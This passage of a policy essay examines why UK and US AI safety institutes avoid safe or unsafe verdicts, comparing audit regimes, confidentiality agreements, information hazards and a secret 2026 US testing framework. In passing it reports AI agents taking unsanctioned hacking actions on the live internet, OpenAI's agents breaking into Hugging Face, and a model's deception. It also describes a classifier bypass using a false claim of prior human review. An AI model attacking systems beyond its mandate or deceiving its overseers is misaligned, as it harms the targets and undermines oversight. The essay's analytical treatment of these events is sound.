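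No developer has to undergo such an audit. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can consider it but doesn't have to presume anything from it. The agency must also state prominently that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system or model. California started with a plan to certify models and give the certificates legal force, but ended up with much the same disclaimer as UK AISI and NIST.

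Nothing in the law forbids an approved auditor from saying that a model is dangerous, but the auditor's independence may be harder to secure. The law lets auditors take payment from the companies they assess, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It also requires that they have no operational dependence on those companies, which could be difficult when testing is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, supplied for free by OpenAI, to investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

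*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks that would help keep the technology "safe and beneficial". Readers could easily expect more than voluntary audits of a company's compliance.

### Illinois audits the company

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, formerly SB 315, makes audits compulsory for some AI developers. Its main duties apply to developers that have revenues above $500 million a year and build the most heavily trained models. From January 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50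 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The auditor does have to give a verdict in the audit report on whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements. The report must also describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it to certify the results. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

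But this verdict covers only the company's conduct, and a company can follow its own rules and still release a dangerous model. The developer defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If it sets them very high, it can pass the audit with a model that a stricter competitor would have held back. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to American securities law, which makes companies disclose the facts and leaves buyers to judge them. Akerman notes that the Illinois law does not empower the state to say which models are good or bad.

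The audit may still assess the model more directly than this comparison suggests. Because developers must follow their frameworks, an auditor has to check whether they tested their models against their thresholds and applied the protections they promised. If a company concluded that a model was below a threshold when its own results suggested otherwise, a competent auditor should notice. That would be close to the second opinion that the institutes could give but don't. But it would come up to a year late, and only where the threshold is precise enough to check.

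### China's pass marks

China shows that a government can set numerical pass marks for AI while the science is still young. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) in the same month that UK AISI published its policy against calling systems safe. Companies that register a generative AI service with the authorities must assess it against these requirements and submit a report. The Standardization Administration of China followed with a full national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

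Under the national standard, at least 90 percent of the model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed types of risk. The company also may not train the model on a source if more than 5 percent of the content sampled from it is "illegal and unhealthy".

The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or meant to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, testers ask the model 300 questions that it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. They also ask 300 legitimate questions, of which it may refuse at most 5 percent. This second limit prevents a company from passing by training its model to refuse everything.

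These figures are easier to apply than a limit on hacking ability would be. At a refusal rate of 95 percent, the standard error on 300 questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{300}} \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 40 American hacking challenges. Testers also don't have to bring out the model's best performance, because they want to know what it usually does when someone asks.

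The standard mainly concerns what a service tells the public. It mostly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the risks it lists include discrimination, disclosure of personal information and answers about China's political system. In the 2024 version, the committee also asked companies to be careful with AI that may be able to deceive humans or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But it put these risks in a general provision about long-term dangers that sets no limit.

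A pass mark of 90 percent would make no sense for dangers such as chemical weapons, because a model that gave a workable recipe for a nerve agent in one answer out of ten would be a disaster. One bad answer in ten may be tolerable under a content standard, where each failure, such as an unfair remark about a profession, does limited harm.

Passing may also be easier than it sounds. Companies that have to meet the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in the introduction to its English translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

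### The European Commission's powers

The European Union comes closest to an official judgement of danger. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models for systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole Union. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

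Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, to check whether the developer complies or to investigate a systemic risk. If its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, it can ask the developer to reduce it. It can also ask the developer to restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

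A European Commission finding of serious concern about a particular model would be much closer to a risk rating than anything the British and American institutes publish. But the Commission doesn't have to approve general-purpose models before their release, and the EU AI Act provides no certificate that they are free of systemic risk. If the Commission never investigates a model, it may have found nothing worrying or it may not have looked.

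| Regime | What someone judges | Who judges | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Content: how often a service's output contains listed risks | The company, in an assessment it submits when registering | The service meets the pass marks or does not |
| California, SB 813 | Company process: internal controls needed to comply with state law | Private auditors, if the company hires one | An audit that courts may consider |
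| Illinois, SB 315 | Company process: compliance with the law and the company's own framework | An independent auditor, every year | The company substantially complied or did not |
| European Union, AI Act | Company compliance and, where necessary, the danger from a model | The European Commission | Fines, or a request to reduce the risk or withdraw the model |

Nobody in these four regimes certifies that an advanced model is free of serious danger, which supports UK AISI's view that such a certificate would claim too much. The Chinese and Illinois rules do lead to verdicts, because lawmakers and standards bodies chose questions that testers or auditors can answer now. An immature science is a good reason not to certify overall safety, but it doesn't rule out a narrower verdict.

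### Why not call a model unsafe?

The Commission can object to a dangerous model without vouching for all the others. UK AISI could in principle do the same, since most of the argument against an official "safe" verdict does not apply to an official "unsafe" one. A mistaken warning deprives people of a useful product but doesn't make them less careful, and a developer could hardly use it in an advertisement. UK AISI's own comparison with an early warning system also fits this role, because the absence of a warning doesn't certify that a model is safe.

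A mistaken warning could lead security teams to avoid a model that would have helped them repair their systems, and it could lose the developer customers. Regulators usually let a company respond before they make a damaging finding, and the AI Act gives developers procedural rights of this kind. UK AISI would need a comparable procedure, which is awkward for a body that describes itself as a research partner and not a regulator. These problems are a reason for care over such findings but don't rule them out.

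If others object that "unsafe" is as vague as "safe", since the danger depends on who can use the model, the institute could name the conditions under which the model is unsafe. For example, it could find that a model is unsafe to release for download because it can attack poorly defended company networks without human help and users can remove its safeguards. This finding would require a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, but not a guess about every possible use.

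A verdict of "unsafe" would also be politically difficult, because the government would have to explain why it let people keep using a model that its own experts had called unsafe. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends giving regulators the power to block releases that appear unsafe, which would resolve this. Without that power, the verdict would mostly put pressure on ministers and the developer. The public may want that pressure, but a government department would understandably hesitate to create it.

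The American government was less hesitant to warn of risks from DeepSeek's models, which it did through CAISI. NIST's rule against endorsing products evidently did not stop it from criticising one. DeepSeek could not retaliate by denying CAISI access, because anyone could download its models. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, could refuse to share their next unreleased model with an institute that had publicly called the last one unsafe.

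## Confidentiality terms and voluntary access

Developers could keep verdicts out of the reports through their agreements with the institutes, which might forbid testers from publishing a judgement. Testers might also withhold a judgement to keep their access to the next model, even if their agreement let them publish whatever they liked. Anyone could check for a written ban if the governments published the agreements, but the agreements would not show whether testers had held back for fear of losing access.

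### What is public about the agreements

US AISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding that gives the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute would also do research with the companies and suggest safety improvements. NIST did not say who would decide what the public learns. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

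CAISI had renegotiated both agreements by May 2026, when it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the older partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs". NIST said that the changes follow the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. It again did not say who controls publication. Within a week, the Commerce Department's link to the announcement led first to an error page and later to CAISI's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

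The texts of the American memoranda, old and new, do not appear to be public, and nobody seems to have obtained them through a freedom-of-information request. It is therefore unknown whether they restrict the conclusions CAISI may state publicly.

In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked the British government whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or has access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results where these sensitivities allow (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not say whether the institute, the department or the developer decides what can be published. The government evidently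 makes exceptions, since UK AISI's director told MPs in September 2026 that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

In another written answer, in March 2026, Narayan said that the government's website has the full details of its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Parallel Parliament. He said the memoranda were meant to support cooperation with industry, and mentioned an assistant that Anthropic is developing for the government's online services. These general memoranda may not be the agreements that govern particular tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the testing took place under the company's "respective agreements" with the two institutes, but doesn't describe any terms for publication. These statements don't show who makes the final decision about what UK AISI publishes.

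### What the agreements evidently allow

The published reports give some idea of what the unpublished terms can contain. The institutes published unflattering findings about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, so the agreements must allow such findings about named models, at least sometimes. It would be odd for a developer to accept these findings and forbid only the word "unsafe", though it might do so because that word would attract more press coverage than any score. UK AISI also had its own reasons for avoiding verdicts, and had ruled out calling any system safe six months before the first American agreements.

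In the Sonnet report, the two institutes planned further tests only as far as their agreements with developers allowed. These agreements might also give developers the right to read a draft or object to parts of it, and nothing public rules this out.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the information developers share with testers. Anthropic gave the institutes models without any protections, the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the exact rules on which requests it prohibits. It also showed them the scores from its classifiers, which screen conversations for harmful content, so they could see how close each attack came to succeeding. The testers found that an attacker could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Another attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. If the testers had published these methods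 before Anthropic fixed the flaws, anyone could have used them.

The testers report their findings to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". In September 2025, UK AISI and NIST (2025) each left most of the public disclosure to the companies, referring readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's blog posts for what the testers had found. This protects users while a flaw remains unfixed, but it lets the developer choose which flaws to describe and how serious to make them sound.

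Keeping attack methods and trade secrets confidential would not stop an institute from publishing a conclusion such as "these safeguards are inadequate for a public release", because that sentence contains neither.

### The refusals of September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that this caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies.

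Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model. It said it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico. But Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation, as Bloomberg reported in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The limit on users doesn't fully explain the decision. Ticong points out that UK AISI had been able to test the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted it to selected American organisations.

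UK AISI lost its test a few weeks after it disclosed its agents' unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 involved Mythos 5. Anthropic accepted that the model's behaviour had contributed to the episode, and it paused some external hacking evaluations while it tightened its controls. That pause alone could explain the loss, though Anthropic might have been punishing the institute for an embarrassing report.

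Another explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as calling this "our policy with every new frontier model". OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, which fits such a policy only if American testers had finished testing it first.

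A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. The request may also explain the missing test of Mythos 5.1, but nobody has said publicly whether the White House made it before 1 September. Such a request would fit with reports from CNBC's sources that summer that the White House was already deciding who got access to the two companies' most advanced models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

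On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Rozen writes in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without angering the White House. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays that the change also covered Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by Narayan. In a speech the next day, Narayan spoke of working with the Americans "to retain access", which Britain had lost until the reversal. He was more candid when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

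These events prove that UK AISI can lose access overnight, but not that it loses access for being critical. The only official reason was American security, and the request also covered OpenAI.

### What a harsh verdict might cost

An institute could reasonably fear retaliation even if no developer has ever threatened it. Suppose that a harsh verdict would raise the chance of the developer refusing all of its next $n$ tests by $q$, and that each test is worth $v$ to the government. The expected cost of publishing the verdict is then

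$$C = q \times n \times v.$$

If publishing raises the chance that a developer refuses further tests by 10 percentage points, and the developer would otherwise have allowed ten more, the expected loss is one test. The institute should publish only if the benefit to the public is greater than the value of that test. The loss may be greatest when the testers are most worried, because a developer with a dangerous model today will probably have a more dangerous one next year, which is the model the government most needs to test.

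Publishing damaging scores carries a similar risk, and the institutes still do it. But a verdict is probably the easiest thing for an institute to give up when it depends on developers for access. Without one, the institute can still advise ministers in private, outside researchers still get their data, and the developer avoids a headline saying that the government considers its product unsafe. Only the public loses much, and it has no control over whether the institute gets access.

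Refusing a test has drawbacks for the developer too. Anthropic wrote that the two institutes had "materially improved" the security of its systems, and it would lose that help if it refused. It would also face questions about what it was hiding, as it did over Mythos 5.1.

American developers have a further reason not to offend CAISI, because the US government can hurt them in other ways. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. If fear of losing access were the main reason for the missing verdicts, CAISI would probably judge American models more freely than UK AISI does, but it doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI has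 its own reasons to stay on good terms with the companies, since it has no permanent basis in law and also serves as the AI industry's main contact in the US government.

There appears to be no public evidence that anyone softened a report, despite the incentive to do so. Such evidence might be a draft with a verdict that the final version lacks, or a former tester's account of pressure to remove it. The closest evidence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 interviews, in which many evaluators said that current testing practices suit companies better than the public or regulators, as Computer Weekly reported. The think tank concluded that voluntary access influences how testers design their evaluations, but this doesn't show that anyone deleted a conclusion.

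In September 2026, UK AISI published its findings on deception and unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's Astra, even though OpenAI had recently given it early access and it could not access Mythos 5.1. This is some evidence that the institute is not mainly afraid of developers, since such fear would have given it good reason to keep quiet.

### Models that needed nobody's consent

If confidentiality or fear of refusal explains the missing verdicts, verdicts should appear where neither applies. The table compares three cases.

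| Models tested | Could an agreement have limited publication? | Could a harsh verdict have cost future access? | Verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Five public models, May 2024 | Possibly | Yes, if their developers had unreleased models to share | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with downloadable parameters | No sign of any agreement | Hardly | No |

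Confidentiality terms and the need for voluntary access may help explain why UK AISI gave no verdicts on the five models it reported on in May 2024. The models were already on sale and the institute needed no special permission to use them, so secrecy about an unreleased product can't be the reason. But it may have had agreements with some of the developers that also covered their public models, as the later American memoranda did. It also wanted access to their next models, and Politico had recently reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give it the early access they had agreed to. A harsh verdict on a public model could have made negotiations over access harder.

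DeepSeek V4 Pro is a much better test, because DeepSeek was giving CAISI no early access that it could withdraw, and CAISI still gave no verdict. Kimi K3 is slightly less clear, because the institutes tested it before its parameters could be downloaded and so depended on whatever access Moonshot offered. They gave no verdict on that model either.

The incentive could still have worked indirectly. An institute that avoids verdicts to protect its relations with American developers might also avoid them for Chinese developers, because if it gave a verdict on DeepSeek, people would ask why OpenAI never gets one. This is plausible for UK AISI, which states a general policy. It is less convincing for CAISI, which already treated the two groups differently when it warned about the risks of DeepSeek's models. Dependence on goodwill, along with CAISI's political instructions, may well explain part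 of that difference in tone. It doesn't explain well why even the harsher reports give no verdict.

Confidentiality explains missing names and details better than it explains missing verdicts. By April 2026 UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament, but it had published named reports on only a few of them. CAISI had also tested some models that were still unreleased, and naming one could reveal to competitors what a company is about to sell. This reason is weaker for the five public models of 2024, which had already launched, though their developers still had reputations to protect.

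Missing details can make a verdict harder to defend because readers can't check the evidence for it. The redacted audit reports in Illinois are a partial solution, and an institute could similarly publish its judgement but withhold the attack methods behind it. Readers would have to trust some of the judgement without checking it, as they already do when a developer says its own safeguards are good enough.

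## Information hazards and national-security secrecy

Testers would have reason to keep some findings secret even if every developer agreed to let them be published. Tests for dangerous abilities produce many information hazards, meaning facts that are dangerous to spread, because testers have to imagine what an attacker would do and record what works.

### What a report could give away

The clearest example of an information hazard is a working attack. When a model breaks into a simulated company network, the record of its steps could help someone break into a real one. This hazard usually fades once the developer has blocked a jailbreak or a software company has repaired the flaw. Testers can then publish the details without much risk, so they only need to delay publication.

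Test questions stay sensitive for longer than flaws that a company can fix with a software update. Publishing the questions spoils the test, because later models learn the answers. In biology, the questions can also help beginners directly, because a set of questions about why laboratory experiments fail is a list of the mistakes that hold them back.

A report can also reveal the paths to harm that testers have worked out. Suppose an institute announces that a model is dangerous because it can help with a particular step in producing a toxin. Would-be poisoners then learn that specialists consider this step a serious obstacle, and anyone who had been working on a different step learns where to focus instead.

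Even a bare ranking of models can be hazardous. Suppose a beginner has a 1 percent chance of making a weapon with any of four models and a 5 percent chance with a fifth. If the beginner picks a model at random, the average chance is

$$\frac{4 \times 1\% + 5\%}{5} = 1.8\%.$$

The ranking contains no recipe, but a beginner who has read it picks the fifth model and has a 5 percent chance of success, nearly three times that of a beginner who hasn't.

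How much a ranking of models reveals to attackers depends on whether they could work it out themselves. In hacking they often can, by trying several models on a practice target and seeing which one helps them break in. A beginner in biology may not be able to tell good advice from bad until an experiment fails weeks later. Naming the most helpful model therefore probably does more harm in biology than in hacking.

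### The withheld findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known case of withheld results in these reports concerns biology. In their November 2024 summary on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI explain that the biology results come only from American tests, because UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". UK AISI gave no reason. It may have feared an information hazard, its results may have been inconclusive, or they may have drawn on secret intelligence.

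The two institutes may have asked different kinds of questions. US AISI's multiple-choice questions covered ordinary laboratory work, and an attacker learns very little from a score on them. If UK AISI asked Sonnet questions more closely related to weapons, the results would have been more sensitive.

UK AISI published biology findings in May 2024 and December 2025 without naming the models, but it has named several models in its hacking reports. This would make sense if UK AISI worried about telling people which model helps most with biology, though it has not given that explanation.

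### How much a verdict reveals

A pass-fail verdict contains very little information. If readers expect a share $p$ of models to be above a threshold, the verdict on one model gives them on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If readers expect one model in ten to be above the threshold, the verdict is worth about 0.47 bits. A score out of 50 can be worth up to 5.7 bits, and a list showing which of the 50 exercises the model solved can be worth up to 50.

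Even a verdict that contains little information could help an attacker choose between models by showing which one is above the threshold. But the verdict contains no instructions, and it often adds nothing to what the developer has already announced. Anthropic has said that Claude Opus 5.5 reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology. If UK AISI publicly agreed with either finding, attackers would learn almost nothing new.

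The hazard would be greater for an open-weight model whose developer had published no such finding. A warning would point attackers to a model that nobody could take away. It would also alert defenders, so the institute would have to judge whether it would help attackers or defenders more.

Withholding verdicts only for dangerous models wouldn't work either. Suppose an institute declares four models below its threshold and then publishes a report on a fifth that doesn't mention the threshold. Readers will conclude that the fifth model is above it. To hide which models are dangerous, the institute has to withhold its verdicts on the harmless ones too.

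It is possible to calculate how consistent the silence has to be. Suppose readers start with a 10 percent suspicion that a model is above the threshold. The institute never announces that a model is above it, and it also says nothing about a share $s$ of the models below it, perhaps because some tests were incomplete. After a silent report, the probability that the model is above the threshold is

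$$P(\text{above} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9s}.$$

If the institute is silent about one in ten of the harmless models, its silence about a model raises the probability that the model is harmful from 10 percent to 53 percent. If it is silent about half of them, the probability rises to 18 percent. The probability stays at 10 percent only if the institute is silent about all of them. Governments use the same reasoning when they refuse to confirm or deny secret operations, including ones that don't exist.

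This is the best information-hazard argument for giving no verdicts at all, but it works only if a finding that a model is above the threshold is too dangerous to publish. An institute that announced findings both above and below the threshold would have nothing to hide by staying silent. Developers announce above-threshold findings about their own models, so publishing them can't always be too dangerous.

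The argument also fits hacking poorly, because UK AISI isn't consistently silent about it. It has said publicly that Claude Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, so readers can already wonder about models it hasn't said this about. Consistent silence may help explain the missing verdicts on biology, but it doesn't explain why UK AISI gives no verdict after describing in detail how a model broke into a network.

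### The executive order of June 2026

In 2026 the American government began keeping the standard itself secret. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" of AI. Its third section gave officials 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how well models can hack, and a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models early.

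The measurements determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't define. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Participating developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before anyone else outside the company gets it. Selected "trusted partners" can then use it before the general release.

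Calling a model "covered" means that it has crossed a capability threshold set by the American government. This is a stronger conclusion than any in CAISI's published reports, though it doesn't mean the model is unsafe. The government now has an official who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it does not make the threshold or the decisions public.

Dean Ball, who had earlier advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. He also saw little benefit in the 30 days and asked what intelligence agencies would do in that time to make a model safer. Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* includes these comments, along with Ball's suspicion that the benchmark is secret because officials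 would fail to agree on anything better than a threshold of $10^{26}$ computing operations in training and wanted to hide this. Ball had no way of checking his guess, but if it is right, publishing the threshold would embarrass the government without helping any attacker.

### The halt to CAISI's public assessments

Within about a week of the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while the order was being carried out. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models for the government. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

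The sources described a struggle over who should control the testing. Some officials thought the halt showed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and some complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, wanted the centre to keep its power. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross's work. None of the sources mentioned a CAISI report that had helped an attacker, so the halt may have been as much about control as about hazardous information.

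A few days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government acted without publishing an assessment of the models, so customers lost access without a test report that might have explained why. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before the suspension, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

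CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July, during the halt, but CAISI does not appear to have published a comparable assessment of an American model since the halt began. The halt was reportedly due to work on the executive order, but it continued after the order's 60-day deadline passed at the start of August. By November, CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, according to the Associated Press.

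### The testing framework

The White House met that deadline. An unnamed official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was ready but would not describe it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it in September.

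Under the order, the framework should set out how the government protects a developer's model and trade secrets during early access, what it may use the model for, and which partners get the model early, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Some of these details, such as how the government guards against dishonest employees and which companies already have a copy, could help someone steal an unreleased model.

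Large developers under review helped shape the rules, which the public can't read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to Politico's reporting, as relayed in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, while developing a model, and the White House agreed.

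Smaller companies were in a worse position. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. A coalition from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy favours big firms. The harm to smaller firms may be limited for now, because the framework reportedly covers only the most advanced proprietary models, which few companies can build. But a company that hopes to build one would still want to know the rules before it invests.

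### The lawsuit and the refusal

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they accepted and the criteria for early access. The group stresses that it isn't asking for classified information, the benchmark or the threshold. Even if it got everything it asked for, the public would still not know how capable a model has to be before the government treats it as covered.

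Protect Democracy relied partly on the official's statement on 3 August that things being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group also argued that only the method for measuring models was supposed to be classified under the order, and that the government had already shared the framework with private companies.

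The complaint compares this secrecy with the response to a real attack. About six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. Protect Democracy argued that people working on such failures couldn't know whether the government's framework tests for them. The response to the attack shows that a company can explain a serious security failure in detail, although OpenAI controlled what it left out.

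The government first released 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything. Marcus learned little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and its legal basis.

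On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

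| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential advice within government |
| Draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cites on legal authority | 7 pages | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

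The government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security" and that it couldn't separate out any part of the records for release. It made the business claim because the names of trusted partners came from the developers' confidential customer lists.

The national-security exemption applies only to information the government has properly classified, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the framework afterwards, as American rules allow under certain conditions, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. No court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December.

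### Hiding the detail and hiding the standard

Officials have some good reasons for secrecy. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House argued that national-security tests may contain classified information. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggested that early access gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it may want for attack as well as defence. If the NSA learned from a model how to break into a foreign network, it would be very unlikely to publish the method.

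These reasons apply to the tests and what the government learns from them, but they are much weaker for the standard used to judge the results. OpenAI has published the cut-off for its virology test but not the questions, so readers can see what result would worry the company without learning how to grow a virus. Cooley notes that the European Union also publishes its criteria for classifying models.

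The order allows officials to share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", according to Axios. Secrecy may therefore not stop developers from training or testing a model so that it ends up just below the threshold, and independent researchers who might catch them may not know what the threshold is. Secrecy might also keep foreign governments from learning what American officials fear most, though they would learn little from a broad definition like OpenAI's.

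Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts secrecy for anything that could help an attacker, but not for the criteria or the definition of a covered model. It argues that outside testing should build trust by giving the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. People may suspect favouritism if the government approves a model under secret rules, or a grudge if it blocks one, and even entirely fair officials would have no way to prove their fairness.

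The Semafor columnist had a less sinister explanation, that the government might not have much of a method to hide yet. He compared AI testing to aviation in the 1920s, which became safer over decades through regulation and experience. He may be right, but being immature is a reason to be modest about the method and doesn't make it dangerous to publish. Outsiders could also help improve it if they could read it.

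The government may not be able to keep its verdicts secret, because people can see their consequences. In June, OpenAI limited its new models to government-vetted partners at the government's request. If a developer delays a model for a month and then gives it only to vetted partners, outsiders will suspect that the NSA director has designated it as covered. They could be wrong, since developers also restrict models for their own reasons, and they still wouldn't know which capabilities the designation requires.

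## Criticism that summaries without verdicts weaken accountability

The NSA director's decision to designate a model as covered is a kind of verdict, but it is secret, so the public can't use it to hold anyone to account. Some critics make almost the opposite complaint about the published test reports, which is that the results are public but nobody has to answer for them.

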